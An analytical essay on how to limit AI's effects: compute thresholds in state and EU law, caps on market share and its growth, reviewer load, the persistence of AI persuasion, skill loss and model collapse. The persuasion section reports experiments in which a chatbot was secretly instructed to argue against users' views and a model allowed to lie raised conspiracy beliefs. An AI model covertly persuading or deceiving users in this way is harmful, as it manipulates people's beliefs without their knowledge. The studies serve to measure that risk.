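The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so it can only rise as the developer continues to change the model. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report on it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their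 models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The bill does not cap the number of operations a developer may use to train a model if it meets these requirements.

California's law has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law also starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right start for a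 technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly explains that California's law is meant to produce evidence for later policies, since acting too early could entrench ineffective ones.

In the EU, a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training determines which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic" risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the number dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The rules were due to become enforceable in August, and in October *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the EU threshold as 10²⁵.

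Algorithmic progress affects thresholds and caps in opposite ways. The EU's threshold now covers many models that are no longer exceptional, while the American thresholds may exclude some of the best. If Anthropic's figure counts everything that California counts, most of this year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under Californian law. The thresholds also apply to each model separately, so a developer could train twenty unrelated models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each, 1.8 × 10²⁷ in total, without any of them crossing the American thresholds.

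Thresholds on training compute don't limit how much a model is used. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that running a popular model can use several orders of magnitude more computation than training it did. It recommends using a threshold as a filter that shows regulators which models to examine more closely, with a mechanism for updating the number. A rough proxy is good enough for that purpose, because if a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer only has to do some paperwork. If the threshold were a cap, the same error would prevent a useful model from being built.

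In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would give California the power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations are not yet law.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a limit that could serve a similar purpose. Companies would log all their computation in hours of processor time, and a rule would limit the share used to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. They estimate that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

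A limit on the share of computing power used for capabilities research moves computation to other uses but doesn't cap the amount that research can use. If a company cut the share from 66% to 20% and then tripled its computing power, capabilities research would use 60% of the original total, almost as much as before. To prevent that, the rule would also need a maximum number of processor-hours per month, which would have to fall as chips and algorithms improved.

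## Limits on market share

Market share is one firm's sales, users or visits divided by the market's total, so it is a fraction, like the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research. It behaves like a stock because most customers stay from one day to the next. But while lead can build up in one field's soil without decreasing in another's, market shares add up to 100%, so one firm's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

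A firm's share can also change when the firm does nothing, and this can push it over a cap. If it serves 50 of a market's 100 customers and a rival's 20 customers give up the product, its share rises to 62.5%. If instead 100 new customers arrive and all choose rivals, its share falls to 25%. A market with only two firms cannot meet a 40% cap, because at least one of them must hold half the market or more.

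### Developers, copies and steered sales

The most familiar figure is an AI developer's share of the market for AI, such as ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbots.

A model can also control much of another market through the firms that use it. If 60 of 100 equally large online shops set their prices with copies of one model, that model sets prices for 60% of sales, even though each shop has only 1% of the market. The shops' individual market shares would not show this concentration.

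AI assistants can steer sales to a supplier. Suppose assistants handle half of all kettle purchases and send 30% of those to one supplier, which also gets 30% of the other half. If an update raises the share the assistants send it to 90%, its share of all kettle sales doubles from 30% to 60%, and its rivals lose 43% of their sales.

The figures in the table below all measure developers' shares. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) also covers ChatGPT's referrals to other websites, but referrals do not measure sales.

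### What makes share persist

A version of the balance equation shows why it matters how easily customers can leave. In a market with two firms and a constant number of customers, let a be the fraction of firm A's customers who switch to firm B each month, and b the fraction of B's customers who switch to A. A's share s is then:

s(t) = (1−a) × s(t−1) + b × (1−s(t−1))

Here 1−a is the persistence β of A's customer base. A's share stops changing at b/(a+b). If both firms lose 5% of their customers a month, A settles at 50%. If A loses only 1% while B still loses 5%, A settles at 83%, and if nobody leaves A, its share rises towards 100%. A firm can take over most of a market by making it hard for customers to leave, without winning over its rival's customers any faster than before.

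Switching costs can discourage customers from leaving, since a company that has built its software around one model has to adapt and retest it before using another. Long contracts also delay departures. If every customer signs for three years and the start dates are evenly spread, only about a third can leave in any one year. Data from users can also improve the product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Some firms can also sell AI with their other products. The expense-management company Ramp writes in *How did Anthropic do it?* that Google's advantage is that it already sells to most businesses and includes its Gemini model in its office software.

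A company can lose market share when rivals become cheaper, better or more reliable. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warns that Anthropic could lose customers to cheaper models and that its users have had frequent outages. Share is also easier to lose when customers already use more than one supplier, because they can move work between them without finding a new one. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, reports that 16% of businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. But he says some may only be trying out a second supplier before they settle on one, in which case the overlap will shrink.

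### How fast AI shares have moved

Several companies publish market share figures, and each measures something different. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* and Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) report Similarweb's estimates of visits to chatbot websites. Fortune (2026) reports Apptopia's figures for apps, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's figures for AI assistants.

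Ramp's index is the percentage of businesses on its platform that pay each AI provider. The October 2025 figures below come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and the April 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The Decoder points out that the index doesn't measure how much each business spends and that most of the businesses are American.

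| Data | Period | ChatGPT or OpenAI | Gemini | Claude or Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarweb, website visits | 12 months to spring 2026 | 77.6% → 53.7% | 7.3% → 26.7% | 1.4% → nearly 8% |
| Similarweb, visits to seven chatbots | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Apptopia, apps | January 2025 to early 2026 | 69.1% → 45.3% | 14.7% → 25.2% | – |
| Sensor Tower, assistants | end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
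| Ramp, paying businesses | October 2025 to April 2026 | 35.8% → 32.3% | – | 14.3% → 34.4% |

ChatGPT's lead shrank quickly by every measure, though its share of visits has since recovered a little. Each company's exact market share is much less certain than this trend. Apptopia put xAI's Grok at 15.2% of the app market early in 2026, while Sensor Tower put it below 5% in May. A 10% cap would have restricted Grok under Apptopia's estimate but not under Sensor Tower's. Similarweb warns in *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) that the data do not fit a single market-share number.

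The Ramp percentages count a business that pays two providers once for each, so they are not strictly market shares. Anthropic gained 20 points in six months while OpenAI lost only 3.5. Overall adoption rose only from 44.8% to 47.6% in the first four of those months, so most of Anthropic's new customers were probably already paying for another AI product.

ChatGPT's share of visits in the first row fell by about 3% of its value each month, a rate that would halve it in 23 months. But ChatGPT could have kept every user it had and lost share only because newcomers chose something else, so the first row does not give its persistence. Sensor Tower estimates that people will have spent about 36 billion hours in AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17 billion a year earlier. In a market that doubles, a firm whose share drops from 78% to 54% still grows by 38%.

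### Caps on the level of share

The United States has limited television ownership since 1941, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, allowed each owner at most three stations. In 2004 Congress told the FCC to let one owner's stations reach no more than 39% of the country's television households. The FCC applies this cap only when it grants a licence or a licence changes hands, according to its draft order to repeal the cap, *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026). An owner can therefore exceed 39% without breaking the rule if its reach grows because people move to its cities.

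The counting method has made the cap much looser than 39%. Analogue stations on ultra-high frequencies (UHF) reached fewer homes, so since 1985 the FCC has counted only half the households in UHF stations' markets. Digital broadcasting removed the disadvantage in 2009, but the FCC has kept the discount, except for a break from 2016 to 2017. An owner with only UHF stations can therefore reach 78% of households and stay within the cap. In March 2026 the FCC waived the cap so that the station owner Nexstar could buy its competitor Tegna. The combined company reaches 80% of households, or 54.5% with the discount, according to Developments Today's *A $6.2 Billion Deal and a Broken Ceiling*. In its announcement of the deal, the FCC (2026) said that Nexstar would have less than 15% of television stations.

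In August 2026 the FCC voted to repeal the cap and judge each deal separately. The repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027 (Federal Register, 2026). The FCC argues that reach is a poor measure of power, since a station counts as reaching every household in its market even if few of them watch. It also argues that the cap, meant to keep national networks dependent on independently owned local stations, has lost its purpose now that networks can reach viewers by streaming. Commissioner Gomez, who dissented, replies that only Congress can change the limit (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2026). Opponents have challenged the repeal in two federal appeals courts and asked one of them to suspend it (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*).

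The FCC is right about reach, but that is a reason to choose a better unit. Judging deals one at a time also has a weakness when the effect accumulates, because each purchase may look harmless and the reviewer has no fixed total at which to stop approving more.

In merger control, US agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it pushes market share or concentration high enough, but the companies can try to prove otherwise. The 2023 guidelines lowered the share that triggers this presumption, according to Kiplinger's *Federal Agencies Finalize Antitrust Guidelines*. They also put more emphasis on serial acquisitions, which addresses the accumulation problem, since ten purchases of 3% each add up to 30%. The guidelines still shape enforcement, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Critics told ION Analytics that they rely too much on concentration and too little on actual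 harm, while a Justice Department official defended the presumption as good law and good policy. Like the television cap, the guidelines apply to deals, so a firm that reaches the same share by winning customers doesn't trigger them.

### A limit on the pace

Australia limits how fast an investor can take control of a company. Voting shares, like market share, are fractions of a whole. Investors may not buy their way above 20% of the votes unless an exception applies. One exception is a takeover bid, an offer to buy out the other shareholders. Another, known as "3% creep", is in AustLII's *Corporations Act 2001* (2001). Investors who have held at least 19% throughout the past six months may buy more, as long as their new total is at most 3 percentage points above what they held six months earlier.

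An investor who starts at 20% and always uses the full allowance has 23% after six months and 26% after a year. The investor reaches 50% after five years and gains a majority six months later. After about twelve years the investor passes 90%, where the prohibition no longer applies. The rule therefore slows a change of control without preventing it. Effective control may come much sooner. ASIC, the regulator, acknowledges in *Takeovers* (2026) that effective control can pass at well below half the votes, and an investor could reach 35% in two and a half years.

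ASIC explains that the delay is meant to give the people affected by a change of control time to make informed decisions, and that large investors must disclose their holdings for the same reason. The limit applies to any six-month period, and an unused allowance does not carry over. An investor who stays at 20% for three years may still add only 3 percentage points in the following six months.

The rule counts net changes. In ASIC's example, an investor holds 19.9% of a company in January. In March the company issues new shares to someone else, which dilutes the holding to 19.0%. In July the investor may buy 3.9%, because the resulting 22.9% is only 3 points above the January level.

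AI shares move much faster than this. Claude's share of chatbot visits rose by 2.9 points in a single month this spring, according to PPC Land. Anthropic rose 20 points in Ramp's index in six months, which would have taken about three and a half years at 3 points every six months.

### Share won by a better product

A pace limit of that kind would have forced Anthropic to turn away businesses that wanted to pay for its models. Those businesses would have had to use a product they liked less, and Anthropic would have had little reason to improve its own. A firm that has reached its cap can also raise its prices, since it is not allowed to serve everyone. These are strong reasons not to cap market share that a firm wins by offering a better product.

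The reply is that a large market share is a concern when the firm can no longer lose it. A firm with 80% of the market has to keep earning its customers' business if they can leave within a month, while a firm with 40% can raise prices or let quality slip if its customers are stuck. ChatGPT's lead shrank quickly, but perhaps only because new users chose its competitors, so this is weak evidence that existing users can easily leave.

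A regulator would do better to follow the same group of customers over time and measure how many leave. Customers may stay because they are satisfied or because switching is hard, so it is more informative to measure how many leave after a price rise, a long outage or the release of a better rival.

If customers can hardly leave, the regulator can make leaving easier before it caps market share. It could limit the length of contracts or require firms to let customers take their data with them. In the two-firm example, if A lost 5% of its customers each month instead of 1%, its market share would fall from 83% to 50% without A ever having to refuse a customer.

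### Matching the limit to the share

No existing rule sets these limits for AI, so the choices here are inferences from the cases above and from the earlier question of what the harm depends on.

A stock limit suits the market share a developer gains by buying competitors. Mergers are hard to undo, so β is close to 1, and limiting only the pace of purchases would delay dominance without preventing it. The limit should therefore apply to the running total of purchases. Share that comes from customers who are free to leave needs no cap. If customers are not free to leave, and measures to make leaving easier fail, the remaining option is to cap the developer's whole share.

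A stock limit also suits the share of a market run by copies of one model, because the harm depends on how much of the market one fault can stop at once. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If one model runs the whole market, the chance that everything stops that day is 1%. If four models run a quarter each and fail independently, the average loss is the same, but the chance that at least half the market stops on the same day is only 0.06%. Being able to switch models within a week doesn't help much, since the damage happens on the first day. The shops in the earlier example cannot see the model's total share, so somebody has to track it across all the firms that use the model.

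When an AI assistant steers sales toward one supplier, the first safeguard should be a rate limit on the supplier's gain in market share. The assistant makes each recommendation separately, so the steering can end overnight, but a rival that has closed for lack of orders may not reopen. If the limit were 3 percentage points every six months, the kettle supplier would take five years to go from 30% to 60%, which would give its rivals time to improve their kettles or make something else. The limit should cover shifts that the assistant's operator causes, for example through an update or a paid placement, but not shifts that occur because users prefer the product. If the steering would eventually leave too few rivals, a stock limit is needed as well.

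## Influence on beliefs, skills and shared knowledge

An AI assistant that recommends a kettle also changes what the shopper believes about kettles. No single limit suits this kind of influence, because its effects last for very different lengths of time. An editor who loses an afternoon to a fabricated paper still has the usual amount of time the next day. An opinion that a chatbot has changed may take months to drift back, and a false reference in a published paper can mislead readers for decades.

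### Reviewers' time

arXiv, a server where researchers publish papers before peer review, receives roughly 24,000 submissions a month, according to Physics Today. Moderators check the submissions, and language models have made papers much quicker to write. CERN Courier reports that arXiv suspends authors over "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist. Some authors who return from a suspension may at first submit only work that has already passed peer review.

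Reviewers' time renews every week, so a rate limit fits the load on them. But unreviewed work carries over, so the backlog is a stock and needs its own limit. If reviewers have 100 hours a week and submissions need 110, the backlog grows by 10 hours a week, and after a year a new paper waits more than five weeks.

arXiv's rule limits both. Each author may make two new submissions per calendar month and have at most three active at any time. If "active" means awaiting a decision, the second number caps each author's part of the backlog. It also narrows the usual gap between windows, since an author with two papers pending on 31 March can add only one on 1 April.

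Both numbers apply to each author, so the rule has the same weakness as per-instance limits. If 12,000 authors use their full allowance, they send 24,000 papers a month.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, asks how long reviewers can keep up if the load keeps growing. He measures the load as the number of submissions multiplied by the hours each one needs. Suppose it starts at W hours a year and grows by a fraction g every year, while reviewers have C hours. The load reaches C after t years, when W(1+g)ᵗ = C, which gives:

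t = ln(C/W) / ln(1+g)

Doubling review capacity adds ln 2 / ln(1+g) years before the load exceeds it, where g is the load's annual growth rate. At 30% growth, each doubling adds 0.693/0.262, or 2.6 years. Slower growth makes the same capacity last longer. If reviewers now have twice the hours they need, their spare time runs out after 2.6 years at 30% growth and after 5 years at 15%. To keep up with 30% growth by hiring alone, an institution would need almost 14 times as many reviewers after ten years.

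Naito assumes the model's parameters and calls its central constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. The evidence he cites shows that AI increases volume, but not that the increase compounds. In a study of more than two million preprints, authors who adopted language models produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. In December 2025, Japan received 2.7 times as many patent applications as in the previous month. Both increases could be one-off jumps, which extra reviewers can absorb. The 2.6-year figure therefore applies only if growth continues.

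Naito's proposal caps the hours that reviewers spend and estimates the load of each submission from things a computer can count, such as pages, patent claims and references. Anyone who exceeds an allowance must prove their identity and then spend their own time waiting. In his simulation, this delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. Most simulated runs lose that advantage if the effect on load wears off within about six years, for instance because authors learn to lower the count without reducing the work of reviewing. Similarly, when the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants wrote fewer claims but kept their patents just as broad.

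A cap on reviewers' hours protects the quality of review but not its speed. When patent examiners get less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, a larger share of which are invalid. Capping how much work reviewers accept prevents such haste, but if demand grows by 30% a year and hours stay fixed, either the share of submissions reviewed shrinks every year or the queue grows without end.

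### How long persuasion lasts

Researchers can measure how long persuasion lasts by asking the same people for their opinion again weeks or months later. In the best-known experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute their evidence, while others discussed an unrelated topic. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who discussed the conspiracy theory than among those who didn't. In a second study, the difference was 12.3 points.

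People in the first study answered again after ten days and after two months, and their belief had not changed significantly. Given the margin of error, it could still have rebounded by up to about 2.3 points. If the effect fades steadily, its half-life is at least nine months.

Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, says that the paper's published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a code error added stray rows to the dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026 contain 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and still show a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the paper's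 results in two independent experiments. The drop itself seems reliable, but Retraction Watch does not mention whether those experiments included a follow-up.

Changes in political opinion have faded faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models across three experiments. In the first, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

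*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. A follow-up of 2,782 people after 5 to 10 months found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. In a separate test, AI raised more money for a charity than the canvassers did, but 4.5 months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

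*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) included a smaller test in which a chatbot presented social media favourably. About 2,500 people answered questions again three weeks later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people for two weeks after AI dialogues meant to increase general intellectual humility, a person's readiness to admit they might be wrong.

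| Experiment | Effect right after | Follow-up | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy beliefs | 16.8 points | 2 months | no detectable fading |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), politics | about 10 points | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), politics | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 3 weeks | 60% |
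| Intellectual humility | 0.19 scale points | 2 weeks | no detectable fading |

How long persuasion lasts appears to depend on what the conversation is about. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found a difference even within one subject. The effect of a model that argued for following moral rules partly faded within two weeks, but the researchers detected no fading for a model that argued for the best overall consequences. The groups had only about 60 people each, so the difference could be due to chance.

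### What repetition adds

Suppose 40% of a conversation's effect on a person's opinion remains after a month. The half-life is then 30 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.4, or about 23 days. If the person has one such conversation every month, the total effect after each of the first four is 1, 1.4, 1.56 and 1.62 times that of a single conversation, and it levels off at 1/(1−0.4) = 1.67 times. Monthly conversations that each move an opinion by 10 points would eventually hold it about 17 points from where it started. If fading were always this simple, a rate limit of one conversation a month would be enough to cap the total.

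However, if the effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, only 1% would remain after five months and 0.01% after ten, whereas 14% remained in the 2026 follow-up. The two experiments used different models and issues, but that probably does not explain so large a gap. As with the wrong entries in dormant customer accounts, part of the effect probably fades quickly and part slowly or not at all.

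Suppose a person has one conversation a month and 14% of each conversation's effect is permanent. The rest fades, so that after a month 40% of the effect remains, including the permanent part. The fading part levels off at 1.23 times the effect of one conversation, but the permanent part grows by 0.14 times that effect every month. After twelve conversations the total is 2.9 times the effect of one and still rising, so a monthly limit would need to be paired with a lifetime limit.

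An effect can grow after the conversation ends. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the shift in moral judgments was larger after two weeks than immediately after the conversation. But the follow-up analysis covered only about 45 people, and the comparison group also shifted in the same direction, so the chatbot may not have caused most of the growth.

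The effects of repeated exposures do not necessarily accumulate, either. Velez and colleagues tested this in ordinary use with a chatbot they built. The 3,160 participants had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

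The weekly surveys showed no clear buildup of persuasion. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The chatbot raised the argument in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics.

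The effect of brief mentions may also fade within days. It was 0.099 standard deviations among participants who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one in the week before it, and 0.034 overall. These groups differ in what people chose to talk about, so the pattern is only suggestive. The experiment is good evidence against a large hidden buildup from passing remarks, but it doesn't rule one out for long conversations that people repeatedly seek out.

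Corrections can also remove an effect on beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that a model permitted to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories, and that later corrections reversed the increase. A ledger should credit such a reversal only after a follow-up shows that it lasted, because people often accept a correction at first, then drift back towards the false belief over the following weeks.

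### Skills that people stop practising

A skill is a stock worth preserving, more like a fish population than a pollutant. Practice increases it and disuse reduces it, so the limit on it has to be a minimum level.

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen but still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% for examinations done without AI. The study covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors.

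The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. Their recovery time is also unknown, because nobody took the AI away and measured how long they needed to return to 28%.

Later work has looked at skills that people fail to acquire when they use AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. In a larger trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, an ordinary chatbot raised mathematics practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Neither experiment tested whether the AI users caught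 up later.

Someone who was once good at a task can probably relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it, but a profession may not recover a lost skill so easily. If a hospital relies on AI for twenty years, the doctors who could teach others to work without it will have retired. The loss would then persist even if the hospital stopped using AI, an effect called hysteresis, although this is so far only a plausible inference.

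Aviation has long used a minimum of this kind. In the United States, a pilot who wants to carry passengers must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A clinic could similarly require each doctor to perform a minimum number of unaided examinations per month. It could also borrow from harvest control rules and reduce a doctor's permitted AI use when their unaided detection rate falls. However, a doctor working unaided may miss a growth that the AI would have found. Simulators or recorded cases could provide part of the practice without that risk to patients.

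### Language and ideas that grow more alike

AI help can improve each piece of writing while making the collection less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better, especially when the writer was less creative, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

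The change extends to speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed recordings of academic talks and podcasts and found that speakers used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. The timing fits an influence from AI, though some speakers may have picked up the words from other people, in which case the effect can spread without further use of AI.

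Qinghan Liu and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on recovery after people stop using AI, with 61 college students. Students who used ChatGPT for creative tasks over several days did better while they had it. When they worked without it, on day 7 and again 30 days later, their creativity was back to where it had started, but their ideas were still more alike than those of the other students. The sample was very small, and a month is too short to show whether the similarity is permanent. There is no evidence on recovery for spoken language, because no large population has stopped using AI.

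A limit per person would miss the effect of AI making people's writing more alike, because a reviewer can't see that similarity by reading only one text. The harm depends on how many people use the same model, as it does when one model sets prices for most shops in a market.

### The published record and training data

False statements in the published record have a persistence β close to 1, because a correction does not delete existing copies. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty of the peer-reviewed papers accepted in 2025 at two leading computer science conferences contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented.

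Even retracting a paper removes only part of its influence. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended a paper that a journal had retracted in 2017, but did not mention the retraction. Of the paper's 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction. AI did not write that paper, but a reference invented by AI could persist in the same way, and no one counts the readers who see it in a chatbot's answers.

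AI text also enters the data on which developers train new models. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned that this could lead to "model collapse". When they trained each generation of a small language model only on the previous generation's output, the models got steadily worse. Rare content tends to disappear first, and later models produce a narrower range of text. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human data in every generation.

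Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the experiment was unrealistic, since the internet keeps old text when new text arrives. They let human and AI data pile up together and found that the models no longer deteriorated without limit. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could prove it. Let v be the error that one generation of AI data introduces. If each generation replaces the last, the errors add up:

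v + v + v + … = nv after n generations

If all data accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total. The error in question is a squared one, so it counts for 1/n²:

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 1.64v

After ten generations the error is 10v in the first case and at most 1.55v in the second. The early errors remain in the stock, but each new batch has less influence on the whole.

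Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues objected that AI data can do harm without causing a runaway decline. In their analysis, even 1% AI data in the training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows, unless the developer gives that data less and less weight. The disagreement is partly about the word "collapse". One side uses it to mean error that grows forever, and the other to mean a model that is worse than human data alone would have produced, so both results can be true. Keeping human data probably prevents a runaway decline, but AI text may still do harm.

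A developer who has kept an archive of human text can replace a degraded model by training a new one on it. Recovering the data is much harder, because an archive from before 2022 contains nothing about later events, and nobody can reliably separate human from AI text in everything written since. The archive is therefore worth protecting as a minimum stock, and developers should record where new text comes from while they still know.

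### What to measure and cap

The following limits are inferences from this evidence, and apart from arXiv's rule none of them is an existing policy for AI.

| Effect | What to measure | Form of limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load on reviewers | Hours that submissions need, and length of the queue | Rate limit on hours, plus a cap on the queue |
| Persuasion | Opinions before, right after and months later, with a comparison group | Rate limit on persuasive conversations per person, plus a lifetime cap if part of the effect stays |
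| Skill loss | Performance without AI | Minimum amount of unaided practice |
| Convergence | Similarity between different people's work | Cap on one model's share of the writing in a field |
| False or AI-written text in the record | Invented references and unlabelled AI text in random samples | Stock limit on uncorrected errors, and a protected archive of human text |

Persuasion is the hardest side effect to measure, because logs don't record how far an opinion moved. An operator can only count attempts and assign each one the average effect found in experiments. Outsiders can count attempts too. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could regularly send the same questions and look for changes. Users also notice it. Participants whose chatbot had secret instructions rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend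 it.

Any such limit also restricts useful information. In one condition of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and slow as a human debater's, about 50 words every 92 seconds. This rate limit eliminated the AI's persuasive advantage over the debaters, but people's ratings of how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points out of 100. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, so a cap that reduces one also reduces the other.

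Requiring accuracy works better here than capping volume. In Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments, telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The people talking to the AI can't enforce this requirement themselves, so someone else has to check its claims. People whom the AI had talked into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative than did people it had talked out of one, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could barely tell when a conversation partner's claims were inaccurate.

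A chatbot can mislead people with true facts by choosing which ones to mention. A cap on attempts to persuade is therefore more useful against one-sided persuasion than an accuracy requirement, provided it covers attempts that the operator ordered and the user did not request. Someone who asks an assistant fifty questions about a medicine should still get fifty answers, but a company that instructs it to favour one political party should have to count every conversation in which the assistant does so.
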